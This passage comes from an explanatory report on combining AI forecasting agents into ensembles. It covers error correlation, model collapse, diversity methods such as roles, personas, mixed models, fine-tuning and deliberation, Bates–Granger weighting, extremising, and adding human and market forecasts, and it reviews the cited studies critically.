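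The exchange helped the models learn from each other. With OPT-350m, a small model from Meta, the science model's prediction error on mathematics fell from 3.1 to 1.8 over 15 rounds when the models generated half of the training data. Without generated data, that error rose to 3.5. The model's error on science questions stayed at 3.3 either way.

The models' answers also became more alike. Vu and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and gives 1 for the closest possible match. In their experiment with Llama models, similarity on science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with the exchange and fell to 0.70 without it. On text from the common book collection, it rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with the exchange and to 0.59 without it, so repeated training on the same books accounted for much of the increase.

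Some of the added similarity may come from both models learning the right answers. The experiment also differs from commercial training. The two models began as copies of one model, and all the new training text came from models, whereas companies also collect new human writing. Vu and colleagues argue that the loop is realistic, citing evidence that AI generates up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. That evidence supports the claim that models can be trained on one another's output, but it doesn't show how much this has changed any leading model's forecasts.

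When models train on their own or one another's output, using more models may slow the damage. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen small models. After each round of training, they pooled and shuffled the models' output, then divided it among the models for the next round. They measured how well the models predicted unseen human-written text.

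A single model trained on all the data did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Four models had the best average over ten rounds. The sixteen models started badly, since each had only a sixteenth of the data, but improved over time. With larger models, sixteen did best after ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text reduced the differences but left the pattern much the same.

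The result is compatible with Vu and colleagues' finding that exchange makes models more alike. A model can learn more from another model's output than from its own, even as the differences that make the exchange useful shrink. But Hodel and West measured diversity by the number of models, and performance by each model's average ability to predict text. Neither measure shows whether the models' errors would cancel in an ensemble. Their smallest models had about 125 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. Researchers have reproduced this loop only in small experiments, none of which measured forecasts.

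### People who pass on models' answers

A user can connect two models by pasting one's analysis into the other for a second opinion, a practice Tshilidzi Marwala describes in United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* (2026). Suppose the first model writes a summary that treats falling inflation as settled, and the analyst gives it to her second model. The second model may improve the prose and confirm the conclusion without questioning the premise. Marwala calls the result "an illusion of independent validation".

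His article offers an argument but no measurements, and it overstates the case by claiming that a model does not scrutinise what it receives from another. The three agents that misread the question about Gemini 3.0's release date corrected themselves after reading one another's reasoning. Still, the analyst can easily avoid the problem he describes by asking the second model before showing it the first model's answer.

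People may also adopt a model's forecast as their own. If many members of a human crowd do so, the crowd is no longer an independent check on the model. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. For each, he compared the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023.

The community's forecasts tended to move towards those of the language models, with a correlation of 0.20. But both could have been moving towards the truth, so Spiro estimated the two influences together:

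change in community forecast = a + b₁(outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂(model forecast − earlier forecast)

Here b₂ measures the community forecast's pull towards the models' forecast, after accounting for movement towards the outcome. The estimate was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073). This implies that if the models' forecast was 20 points higher than the community's, the pull moved the community about half a point towards it. The interval includes zero, so there may have been no pull. The spread of community forecasts across questions did not change detectably either.

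Spiro calculates that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, so its failure to find one is weak evidence against such an effect. He suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but by the same method that number would give only about a 46% chance, and the usual standard of 80% would take about 1,300. The study is more informative about large effects. Even at the top of the confidence interval, a 20-point gap would move the community by only about 1.5 points, so the data fit poorly with widespread copying of these forecasts.

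The timing limits even that conclusion, because Spiro measured the pull towards GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which existed in February 2023. Forecasters who consulted ChatGPT that winter saw answers from an older model, which may have given different probabilities. Metaculus users were also unusually skilled and much more accurate than the three models, so they had little reason to copy a model's forecast. The community forecast is a median weighted towards recent forecasts, and it might hardly move if only a few people copied one.

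By late 2026, human forecasters had better reasons to copy AI agents. An agent that matches the best humans can improve most people's forecasts, so it may be sensible for each person to defer to it. But if the agent wrongly assumes that inflation will keep falling, the people who copy it will make the same mistake. When the analyst then compares her models' forecasts with the human crowd's, she may find that they agree.

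## Building an ensemble whose members err differently

An analyst who can't rely on a human crowd as an independent check can try to make her AI forecasters less alike. She could make their answers more random, give them different roles, use models from more companies, train one on forecasting questions, or let them discuss each question. Each of these changes the forecasts, but not all of them make the errors cancel better.

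The easiest way to lower an error correlation is to add noise, and this makes the ensemble worse. Suppose ten agents' misjudgements each have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a correlation of 0.8, which gives their average a variance of 0.018. If each agent adds its own random number to its forecast, also with a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation falls to 0.4. But the variance of the average rises to 0.021. In general, if s² is the variance of each misjudgement, r is the correlation and N is the number of agents, independent noise with variance t² has two effects:

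- the correlation changes from r to rs²/(s² + t²)
- the variance of the average becomes rs² + [(1 − r)s² + t²]/N

Noise lowers the correlation only by making each agent's own errors larger. It does not change the covariance, rs², which is the floor on the ensemble's error variance however many agents it has. A method can improve a large ensemble only by lowering that floor or reducing a shared bias. A lower correlation therefore helps only if the agents stay as accurate.

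### Temperature and roles

Begin and colleagues tried two easy remedies, using the small Llama model and TruthfulQA questions from their study of monoculture. In one market of ten agents, the temperature ranged from 0.2 to 1.8, so some agents answered much more randomly than others. In another market, each agent had a different role, such as sceptic, domain expert or Bayesian.

| Ten agents with | Error correlation | Market accuracy |
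|---|---|---|
| the same settings | 0.60 | 70.4% ± 5.9 |
| different temperatures | 0.45 | 66.0% ± 3.5 |
| different roles | 0.44 | 73.2% ± 5.2 |

Each market answered 50 questions in each of five trials. The agents with roles got 183 answers right out of 250, and the uniform agents got 176. The intervals overlap widely, so Begin and colleagues treat the lower correlation as the real finding and the accuracy as unchanged. Using different temperatures lowered the correlation by almost as much but also lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, which is roughly what we would expect from added noise. The effects were larger in a separate test with a single temperature of 1.5, where the correlation fell to 0.21 and accuracy fell to 62%, from 69% at a temperature of 1.0.

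Giving agents roles may work unusually well on these questions, because an agent playing a sceptic has a reason to distrust a popular misconception. Forecasting questions rarely have such a familiar wrong answer.

Begin and colleagues rank mixing models first, with a correlation of 0.40, but that figure comes from their earlier comparison of four models. In that comparison, agents answered alone instead of trading, and the same-model correlation was 0.68 rather than the 0.60 found with trading. They also report no accuracy for a mixed team in the trading experiment. And 0.40 is the correlation between two different models, whereas a mixed team usually contains several runs of each. In a team with five Llama agents and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs share a model. If those pairs have a correlation of 0.60 and the others 0.40, the average is 0.49, slightly higher than with roles. The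 results therefore show that adding a second model and assigning roles both lower the correlation on these questions, but not that a second model is better.

### Personas and prompts

The evidence for changing the prompt is weaker on forecasting questions. *Automated Oracle*, an essay on forecasting agents, describes a 2025 experiment in which Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues tried 38 prompts on four models and 100 questions. They told the model to act as a superforecaster in some prompts and to start from a base rate in others. None of the prompts was significantly more accurate than a minimal one. Prompts with similar accuracy could still lead to mistakes on different questions, and if they do, varying them would be an easy way to improve an ensemble.

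Qian (2026), in *Nous*, tested whether personas have this effect. He profiled real traders on Polymarket, describing habits such as how often they bet against the majority and how quickly they changed their minds, and gave each of ten agents running Qwen3.5-122B a different trader's profile. For comparison, ten other agents received neutral text of about the same length, and ten more received only a short standard prompt.

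The profiles made the forecasts slightly more varied than the neutral text did, but the ensemble's Brier score improved by only 0.002, which could easily be chance (p = 0.95). The error correlation was 0.984 with the profiles and 0.991 with the short prompt. Outcome noise accounts for an unknown part of both correlations, so the gaps between forecasts are more informative. Judging by Qian's figures, two agents typically differed by about 4 points with the short prompt and 5 points with the profiles. Spiro's three models typically differed by about 28 points, though on different questions and without search.

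The experiment used only 28 questions, and Qian calculates that it could not reliably detect an improvement smaller than about 0.10, which is more than the agents' entire Brier score of about 0.09. But we can calculate the gain from averaging without a larger sample. The averaged forecast's Brier score is lower than the agents' mean score by exactly the variance of their forecasts, which is about 0.0013 for ten agents that differ by 5 points. Personas could help more by making each agent more accurate, but the experiment showed no sign of that.

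Much of the variety in the profiles was lost before it reached the model. Qian used a program to turn each profile into a written prompt, and the prompts for very different traders had almost the same meaning. Making the profiles more varied did not make the prompts more varied. The questions also left little to disagree about, since many concerned nearly certain interest rate decisions or sports matches that were close to a coin toss. The result is a warning about this way of writing personas but doesn't rule out others.

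Jozefiak (2026), in *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, compared five agents that had different roles and information with five clones that had the same instructions. He set the scoring rule and possible conclusions before starting. All ten agents ran Claude Opus 5. Every morning, they estimated the chance that each of 30 new posts on Hacker News, Reddit and X would pass a set level of popularity within 48 hours. Among the diverse agents, one specialised in how Hacker News ranks posts, one considered whether Reddit's moderators would remove a post, and one saw no recent information.

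On the first night, the five specialists wrote explanations that read like the work of different experts, but on 26 of the 30 posts their forecasts were within 5 points of one another. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.96 for the clones. Jozefiak had planned to check this correlation before trusting any result, and he concluded that diversity from different prompts is superficial "until you make it mechanical".

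Jozefiak reports that the specialists' reasoning did differ over the full trial. Their pooled Brier score was 0.0225, compared with 0.0275 for the clones, and they won on 9 of the 14 nights. If the two teams were equally good, the specialists would still win at least 9 nights about 21% of the time. More importantly, a constant forecast did as well as either team. He attributes this to a base rate he wrote himself, which was wrong by a factor of 15.

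A constant forecast can score this well only if popular posts are rare. Given these scores, at most about 3% of the posts can have passed the bar, or around a dozen of the roughly 413 he scored. That is too few to show whether the specialists had useful insights. The trial does show that agents can have different roles, information and forecasts without any of them beating a constant. A team that beats its clones may still forecast poorly, so an analyst should include a constant forecast in the comparison.

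### Choosing the models

Aitchison and colleagues tested different combinations of models on 113 questions from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025. The five models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a version of OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had trained to forecast. There are 126 ways to divide five forecasts among five models, and the researchers scored the 101 that took no more than three from any one model.

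The best team took two forecasts from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, as removing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points. Mantic's model was next, at about 0.6 points. Mantic's model also helped in mixtures of three models. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding Mantic's model gained about 2.7.

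However, the experiment favours mixed teams in two ways. It allowed at most three forecasts per model, which excluded every single-model team, so the best team had to be mixed. Aitchison and colleagues also ran each model three times per question and used the mean of those runs, however many forecasts a team took from that model. A team with four models therefore drew on twelve runs, while a team with two models drew on six. Some of the apparent gain from variety may instead come from averaging away more randomness.

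The researchers also chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, which makes the winner look better than it would on new ones. To see how much luck might matter, suppose the difference between two teams' scores has a standard deviation of 10 points from question to question. Their average difference over 113 questions would then have a standard error of 0.9 points. Grok 4's 1.7 points would be a little less than two standard errors, even before allowing for the fact that the team was the best of 101. Choosing the team on half the questions and scoring it on the other half would have been a fairer test.

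The researchers work for Mantic, which sells forecasts from systems of this kind and had trained one of the five models itself. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the result. Even if Grok 4's advantage is real, it was measured with one set of models on one set of questions. A later version of Grok could lose the advantage if xAI made it more like its competitors' models.

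Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used much more data to test whether two weaker forecasters could match a stronger one. They took 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information, and formed 16 groups in which all members had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In 11 of the 16, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest member. In all 16, at least one pair came within 5% of the strongest member's Brier score. Adding more models did not consistently improve the result.

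The researchers tested 1,121 pairs, or about 70 per group, so the most successful pair in each group probably did well partly by luck. But they identified the strongest forecaster by its score on the test questions, so luck probably raised its score too. They also learned the weights for each pair from separate questions. The study is good evidence that useful pairs exist, but an analyst would still have to find one before knowing the outcomes.

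It's also unclear how much more a second company's model adds than another run of the first. FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* reports that two runs of a Claude Opus 4.6 agent each had a Brier score of 0.130 on 1,367 questions. Averaging those two runs with one run each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave a score of 0.125. FutureSearch recommends running agents twice, but the four-run average combines repetition with a change of models. The average of the two Claude runs alone would have shown how much repetition contributed. At about $0.55 per question for each Claude run, repetition is cheap enough to be worth trying before paying for anything more complicated.

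### Training a model to forecast

A developer can try to change a model's habits through fine-tuning instead of searching for a model with different ones. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a narrower task. In March 2026, Mantic described how it trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event happen before this date?" For each question, the model read evidence that other agents had collected, then reasoned to a probability eight separate times. The training made the model more likely to repeat the reasoning behind its better-scoring forecasts and less likely to repeat the rest.

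Suppose four attempts at a question give 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%, and the event does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.04, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.185. The first two beat the mean, so training reinforces the reasoning behind them and discourages the reasoning behind the other two. The model learns very little from one question, because the event might have been likely and failed to happen by chance. Over thousands of questions, though, training repeatedly penalises a model that leans towards Yes. Preference optimisation has no such check unless the people comparing the answers happen to know the outcomes.

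Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, found a change in this direction. They trained the same base model on 7,076 questions made from news events, 27% of which resolved Yes, and tested it on 965 others. The model's Brier score was 0.186 before training and between 0.165 and 0.173 afterwards, depending on the scoring rule used as the reward. The trained model also gave low probabilities much more often and was better calibrated.

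Fine-tuning can make a model more accurate, but whether it makes the model's errors different from other models' is less certain. Mantic's fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b scored 45.8, up from 38.6 before fine-tuning and slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0. Mantic describes the model as decorrelated from the leading models. But Aitchison and colleagues didn't include the original gpt-oss-120b in the pool from which they built their teams, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning made the model different or it already was.

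The training data may also have leaked information about the test period. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions resolved between May and July 2025. The two sets shared no questions, but research collected for a question from late 2025 could mention events from that summer. If the model learned even a few such facts, it would seem more accurate than its competitors and less like them.

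Turtel and colleagues also tested whether the choice of reward affects which kinds of error remain. They trained five versions of the model with five scoring rules, all of which encourage honest probabilities but penalise mistakes differently. The Brier score limits the penalty for a confident mistake, whereas the logarithmic score penalises it much more heavily. Versions with similar accuracy had different estimated amounts of bias, useful information and random noise. A developer might be able to build a varied ensemble from one model by changing the reward, but nobody has yet tested this. The main comparison used only one training run for each rule, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

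If many companies adopt fine-tuning, their models could become more alike again. Mantic already used the same base model and training service as Turtel and colleagues, with questions from nearly the same period. *Curating the Future* describes a similar method for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with questions generated from daily news. Some of the resulting similarity would be harmless, because error correlations rise as forecasters improve, even if their misjudgements remain unrelated.

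Models trained on the same outcomes could also learn the same chance error. Suppose central banks in a certain position cut rates 40% of the time, but 50 of the 100 such cases in the training questions happened to end in a cut. Two models that learn from those cases will both forecast about 50%, which is 10 points too high. If each had learned from its own 100 cases, each would typically be off by about 5 points by chance, often in opposite directions, so averaging their forecasts would remove some of the error.

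Training models on separate questions would only partly solve the problem if the questions covered the same months. If inflation fell throughout that period, for example, every set of questions would reward a model for expecting it to keep falling. To measure how serious this is, researchers could train two different base models on the same questions, then on separate ones, and compare the correlation between their errors before and after training in each case. Mantic trained only one base model, as did Turtel and colleagues, so their results can't be used to make this comparison. In the meantime, a developer who wants variety could train each model on questions from a different period, though each would then have fewer examples.

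### Letting the members deliberate

Deliberation usually makes forecasts more alike, since agents that read one another's reasons tend to converge. It can still improve the ensemble if agents abandon more mistakes than they pick up. Schneider and Schramm tested this with the groups of three described earlier, which combined the same or different models with the same or different evidence. After making their first forecasts, the agents read one another's probabilities and reasons, then forecast again. These are the Brier scores of each kind of group's median forecast:

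| Group | Before | After | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same evidence | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Different models, different evidence | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Same model, same evidence | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.12 |
| Same model, different evidence | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.90 |

Both kinds of mixed group improved by a similar amount, while groups made up of one model did not improve. Schneider and Schramm suggest that a model learns little from other models that share its tendencies. Their tests compare each kind of group only with itself, so they don't directly show that mixed groups benefit more. In a rough check using the published figures, the mixed groups' change was better than the single-model groups' by about 0.016 (standard error about 0.006) when the agents had the same evidence, which is unlikely to be chance alone. When the agents had different evidence,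 the difference was 0.009 (standard error 0.011), which could easily be chance.

Even the clearer result is tentative. Its p-value of 0.014 is the lowest from four tests, and it rises to 0.056 after a standard correction for multiple testing. The single-model groups did badly mainly because Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts got worse after deliberation. The changes for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were small, and none of the three changes was statistically significant. In the mixed groups, Gemini could read the reasoning of two models that seemed to forecast better than it did. The improvement may therefore have come from a weak member learning from stronger ones, which would not require independent errors.

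The comparison also doesn't account for the extra computation in a second round, which requires three more model calls, each with a longer prompt than before. Those calls could instead produce three more independent forecasts, and the study doesn't show which option would be more accurate. When every member of the group is the same model, extra independent runs look like the safer choice, since they can at least reduce random variation.

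Li and colleagues found that deliberation lost most of its benefit when agents running one model all had the same evidence. That doesn't contradict the gain in Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups, because a different model can contribute an argument the others missed even when it has no new facts.

Copies of one model may also benefit from deliberation when an argument can expose a mistake. On TruthfulQA, Begin and colleagues had ten Llama agents debate, one of them told to argue for the wrong answer. The group was right 74.0% of the time, against 70.2% for a single agent. When nine of the ten argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 44.0%. Whether debate corrects or spreads an error therefore depends partly on how many members start with it, which makes debate a poor defence against a premise that most of them share.

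A useful discussion among the agents will probably make the ensemble more accurate, even though it raises the correlation between their errors by bringing their forecasts closer together. An analyst who wants to know how independent the agents are should measure the correlation before the discussion, and judge the discussion by its effect on accuracy.

### When a different label means a different error

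Adding a member with a new role, a new prompt or a model from another company helps an ensemble only if that member judges some questions better than the others do, and by enough to move the average. Finding better evidence is not always enough. The Claude agent that overlooked the COP30 climate summit gave Brazil's waste bill a 30% chance of passing, and the bill later passed. FutureSearch reports that a second Claude run found the summit and recognised that the government would want a success to show there, but still forecast only 35%, so its error was nearly the same.

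The same standard applies to the analyst's central bank question. If she tells one model to be a sceptic and its forecast drops from 90% to 88%, the role has changed little except the explanation. If the forecast drops to 60% because the model no longer assumes falling inflation, the role is testing the assumption that the other models share. But the forecast could also drop to 60% because the model would go lower on any question, and she can't tell which happened from one question.

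She needs many resolved questions to distinguish them, probably more than most of these studies used. Suppose she wants to detect an improvement of 0.005 in the Brier score, about the size of FutureSearch's gain from averaging four runs. If the difference between the two ensembles varies from question to question as much as the clearest change in Schneider and Schramm's experiment did, she will need about 800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The fairest comparison for her three models is with three runs of the best one, given the same evidence and budget. If those runs do just as well, using models from different makers has not given her usefully different errors.

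## Combining forecasts and testing their common assumptions

If the analyst finds two forecasters whose errors differ, she still has to decide how much weight to give each. A simple average ignores their past records. In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed how to set the weights using the size of each forecaster's errors and the correlation between those errors.

### Weighting by accuracy and correlation

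Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two forecasters' errors, and ρ the correlation between the errors. As before, assume that the errors average zero. If the first forecaster gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is smallest when

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.35. The last three columns give error variances:

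| Error correlation | Weight on the better forecaster | Best combination | Simple average | Better forecaster alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| 0.857 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| 0.9 | 1.19 | 0.089 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

The weaker forecaster gets a positive weight only if the correlation is below σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.857 here. At a correlation of 0.9, its weight is −0.19, so if the better forecaster gives 80% and the weaker one gives 70%, the combined forecast is about 82%, higher than either.

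Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why it can make sense to give the weaker of two forecasters a negative weight. Highly correlated forecasters tend to err on the same side of the truth, and the weaker one is usually further away, so the gap between them indicates which way to correct the better one. But the formula can also give impossible answers, such as about 102% from forecasts of 95% and 60%. The potential gain is also tiny, since the best combination has a variance of 0.089, compared with 0.090 for the better forecaster alone.

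Outcome noise inflates error correlations but does not distort these weights. It adds the same amount to both variances and to the covariance, ρσ₁σ₂, so it cancels within both the numerator and the denominator. Shared bias does not cancel. If both forecasters are 12 points too high on average, every combination whose weights add up to one is also 12 points too high on average.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

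The analyst doesn't know the true variances and correlation, so she has to estimate them from past questions. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, simple averages often outperform more sophisticated weighting in practice. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes an explanation by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis: if the best weights are close to equal, errors in estimating them can reduce accuracy by more than unequal weights would improve it.

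The example with a correlation of 0.5 shows how much data this takes. The ideal weights would reduce the error variance from 0.0794 to 0.0769, a reduction of about 0.0025. Estimating the weights from n resolved questions adds back roughly 0.0769/n on average, so the analyst needs about 31 questions to match the simple average. With ten forecasters, she would have to estimate nine weights, which would add about nine times as much error variance. If the ideal weights offered the same proportional reduction, she would need about 280 questions to match the simple average.

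*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) finds that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are, and that the relationships between forecasters may change over time. Such changes are a serious problem with language models, because a company can replace a model before enough questions have resolved to estimate its weight. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes part of the puzzle to how combinations are compared. When two combinations use the same forecasters, variation in the underlying forecasts can hide a real difference between the weights.

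A long record makes better weights possible. Radchenko and colleagues note that forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, and they show that choosing the lower limit from the data can work better. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, their method improved on the simple average by up to 20% for economic growth and by more than 20% for unemployment. These were among the better results, from economists who answered the same questions repeatedly. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) makes estimated weights more competitive by using the similarity between successive errors in a series. An analyst with fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions has no such series, so a simple average is the sensible starting point.

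### Extremising

Weights that are positive and add up to one always give a forecast between the members' forecasts. Yet three agents that each say 70% for independent reasons should together say about 93%. To get there, the analyst can extremise, which means moving the pooled probability away from 50%. A common formula multiplies the average log odds by a number d:

log[P/(1 − P)] = d × average of log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)]

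where the pᵢ are the members' forecasts and P is the result. If d is 1, three forecasts of 70% stay at 70%. If d is 3, they become 93%.

The right d depends on how much of the evidence overlaps. Suppose N forecasters start from even odds and each receives a noisy signal of the answer. If the noise is normally distributed and has the same correlation ρ between every pair, the best d is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. This is the formula for the effective number of forecasters, except that ρ now describes the noise in their evidence. For three forecasters who all say 70%:

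| Correlation of the noise | Best d | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 86% |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

Extremising therefore suits forecasters who know different things. If they share a false premise, extremising magnifies their error. Suppose the evidence supports 60%, but the premise leads all three to say 70%. With d at 1.73, the combined forecast is 81%, so the error grows from 10 points to 21. Extremising a pooled forecast of 70% by this amount improves the expected Brier score only if the evidence supports more than about 76%, the midpoint between 70% and 81%.

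*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting agent, tested extremising with d set to √3 (about 1.73), a value proposed by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, extremising improved the Brier score from 0.1140, for the simple mean of ten runs, to 0.1085. The forecasts came from repeated runs of one system, so differences in their information are unlikely to explain much of this gain. A better explanation is that the individual forecasts were too cautious. The report notes that they clustered away from 0 and 1, and correcting for caution helps even with a single forecaster.

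Calibration analysis found that the silicon crowd of 2023 was overconfident, so extremising its forecasts would probably have made them worse. Agreement among models doesn't justify extremising, so an analyst should check the ensemble's past forecasts first. If events given a 70% chance happened 80% of the time, she has grounds to extremise.

### Adding people

Another response to shared assumptions is to add members from outside the group. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) combined 18 language models with people on a task that invites prejudice: judging whether news headlines were genuine or altered by swapping the groups they mentioned, such as men and women. The researchers measured how similar two members' mistakes were with the Q-statistic, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and at most 1. It averaged 0.86 between models and 0.39 between people.

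| Group of eight | Accuracy of simple average | Accuracy with weights by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models and people | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Models with the best exam scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| Those models and people | 67.8% | 81.3% |

A simple average of people and randomly chosen models did slightly worse than models alone. People were less accurate individually, and the average gave them too much influence for the variety they added. The mixed group was ahead once the researchers chose stronger models or learned separate weights for headlines about age, ethnicity and gender. The people-only group gained the most from those weights, as we would expect if its members had different strengths.

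Abels and Lenaerts tested models on altered headlines about men and women. The models gave more credence to good news about women, by about 11 percentage points on average, and the averaged forecasts had the same 11-point bias. The bias was statistically significant in only a minority of the models, but it became significant in their average because averaging removed the scatter. Abels and Lenaerts conclude that averaging models can make bias worse, but their figures support the weaker claim that averaging leaves it in place.

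The task used older models and did not involve predicting future events, so the percentages may not apply to forecasting. Learning the weights also required many headlines with known answers, and few human forecasters will answer hundreds of questions for an analyst. An analyst can at least have people forecast before they see the models' answers. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns that careless use of AI advice may undermine the benefits of human diversity.

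It might be possible to design a model to complement people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) includes prompts for this. One instructs a model to aim for errors that are negatively correlated with human errors, and another instructs it to predict whether people will be too high or too low, then adjust the other way. Good forecasters can't achieve the first aim on uncertain questions, because everyone's error includes the same outcome noise. If that noise has a variance of 0.084 and both forecasters' misjudgements have a standard deviation of 0.15, the covariance of their errors is at least 0.084 − 0.0225 = 0.0615, so it is always positive. A model's misjudgements could still be opposite to people's, but this would require information about where people go wrong.

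### Adding market prices and statistical models

A market price could also be added to the ensemble as an outside member. It reflects the views of people who may have information the models lack, although AI agents increasingly help set it. If the price already reflects all the information in the models' forecasts, the best weight on the models is zero, however many there are.

*AIA Forecaster* gives the most detailed evidence that a weaker forecaster can still improve on a market. Across 322 heavily traded questions, each forecast at five dates, the agent had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market 0.111. A weighted combination scored 0.106, with about a third of the weight on the agent (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47). A simple average would have scored about 0.107, calculated from these figures, so fitting the weights barely improved the score.

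On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, the agent scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. Adding the market price to the agent's forecast did not help, and the report concludes that the price contained no additional information. That conclusion is doubtful, because the report also gives 0.075 as the score for an agent that had already seen the price, and 0.085 as the score for the agent without it.

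In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared models with the market on newer questions. From 14 September 2026, they recorded what four search services returned for 150 open market questions, then gave language models these saved results after the outcomes were known. Every model was less accurate than the market. Where a model was much less accurate, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Combining the market price with forecasts from a model that lacks facts the traders have may therefore improve accuracy little.

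Leakage might explain part of the improvement that *AIA Forecaster* found from combining its agent with the market. Even a small leak could produce a gain of 0.005. The agent searched the web for questions that had already resolved, and *AIA Forecaster* estimates that about 1.65% of search results revealed later information. Removing the flagged results barely changed the agent's score on ForecastBench, but the paper doesn't report the same check for the heavily traded questions. When Tao and colleagues repeated their own searches after the outcomes were known, the results came close to stating the answer for up to 92% of questions, despite date filters.

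The benefit may also depend on the market. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) finds that models contribute less to markets and crowds with more participants. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found a benefit from mixing model forecasts with prices in markets on whether particular words would come up during companies' earnings calls. Perhaps few traders study such questions closely, and a model can read the earlier transcripts. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, by contrast, the average of models without search had about twice the Brier score of the Manifold prediction market at a comparable date. Models like those deserve very little weight beside the price.

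Statistical models can provide a different kind of outside check, because they work from numbers and don't read the articles that may have misled the language models. Xu and colleagues describe many systems that combine the two. They also cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several such systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. Those systems predicted numerical series, where statistical methods are already strong, so we can't infer from the result whether a statistical model would improve an ensemble on yes-or-no questions. For the central bank question, the analyst would also have to check the statistical model's assumptions. If it extrapolates recent inflation, it shares her language models' assumption that inflation will keep falling.

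### Choosing one forecast

Instead of averaging, a system can ask another model to choose the best answer. Variety then helps only if the chooser is good enough. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, express the quality of the chosen answer as

sO + (1 − s)M

where M is the average quality of the team's answers, O is the expected quality of the best one and s is the chooser's skill, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a single strong model scores 70, a varied team averages 60 and its best answer averages 80. The chooser then needs a skill above (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5, before the team is worth using.

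Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 open-ended tasks, including coding, ethics and summarising. They compared each team's final answer with one from a single Claude Opus model, where a win rate of 50% means no difference:

| Team and method | Win rate with original judges | Win rate with independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, judges choose | 81% | 61% |
| Three copies of Claude Opus, judges choose | 51% | 50% |
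| Three different models, majority vote | 50% | 51% |
| Three different models, one model merges the answers | 18% | 31% |

The second column is fairer because the original judges had also chosen the answers they were scoring. It supports the same conclusion with much smaller effects. Merging did badly here, but this isn't evidence against averaging forecasts. Averaging probabilities can cancel errors in opposite directions, whereas blending three essays may produce an incoherent one.

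Forecasts are harder to choose between because nobody yet knows the answer. When *AIA Forecaster* had a language model pick the best of ten forecasts, the result scored 0.1191, little better than the 0.1199 of a single forecast. The simple mean did better, scoring 0.1140. The model's choice was among the three best forecasts 29.7% of the time, compared with about 30% expected from a random choice.

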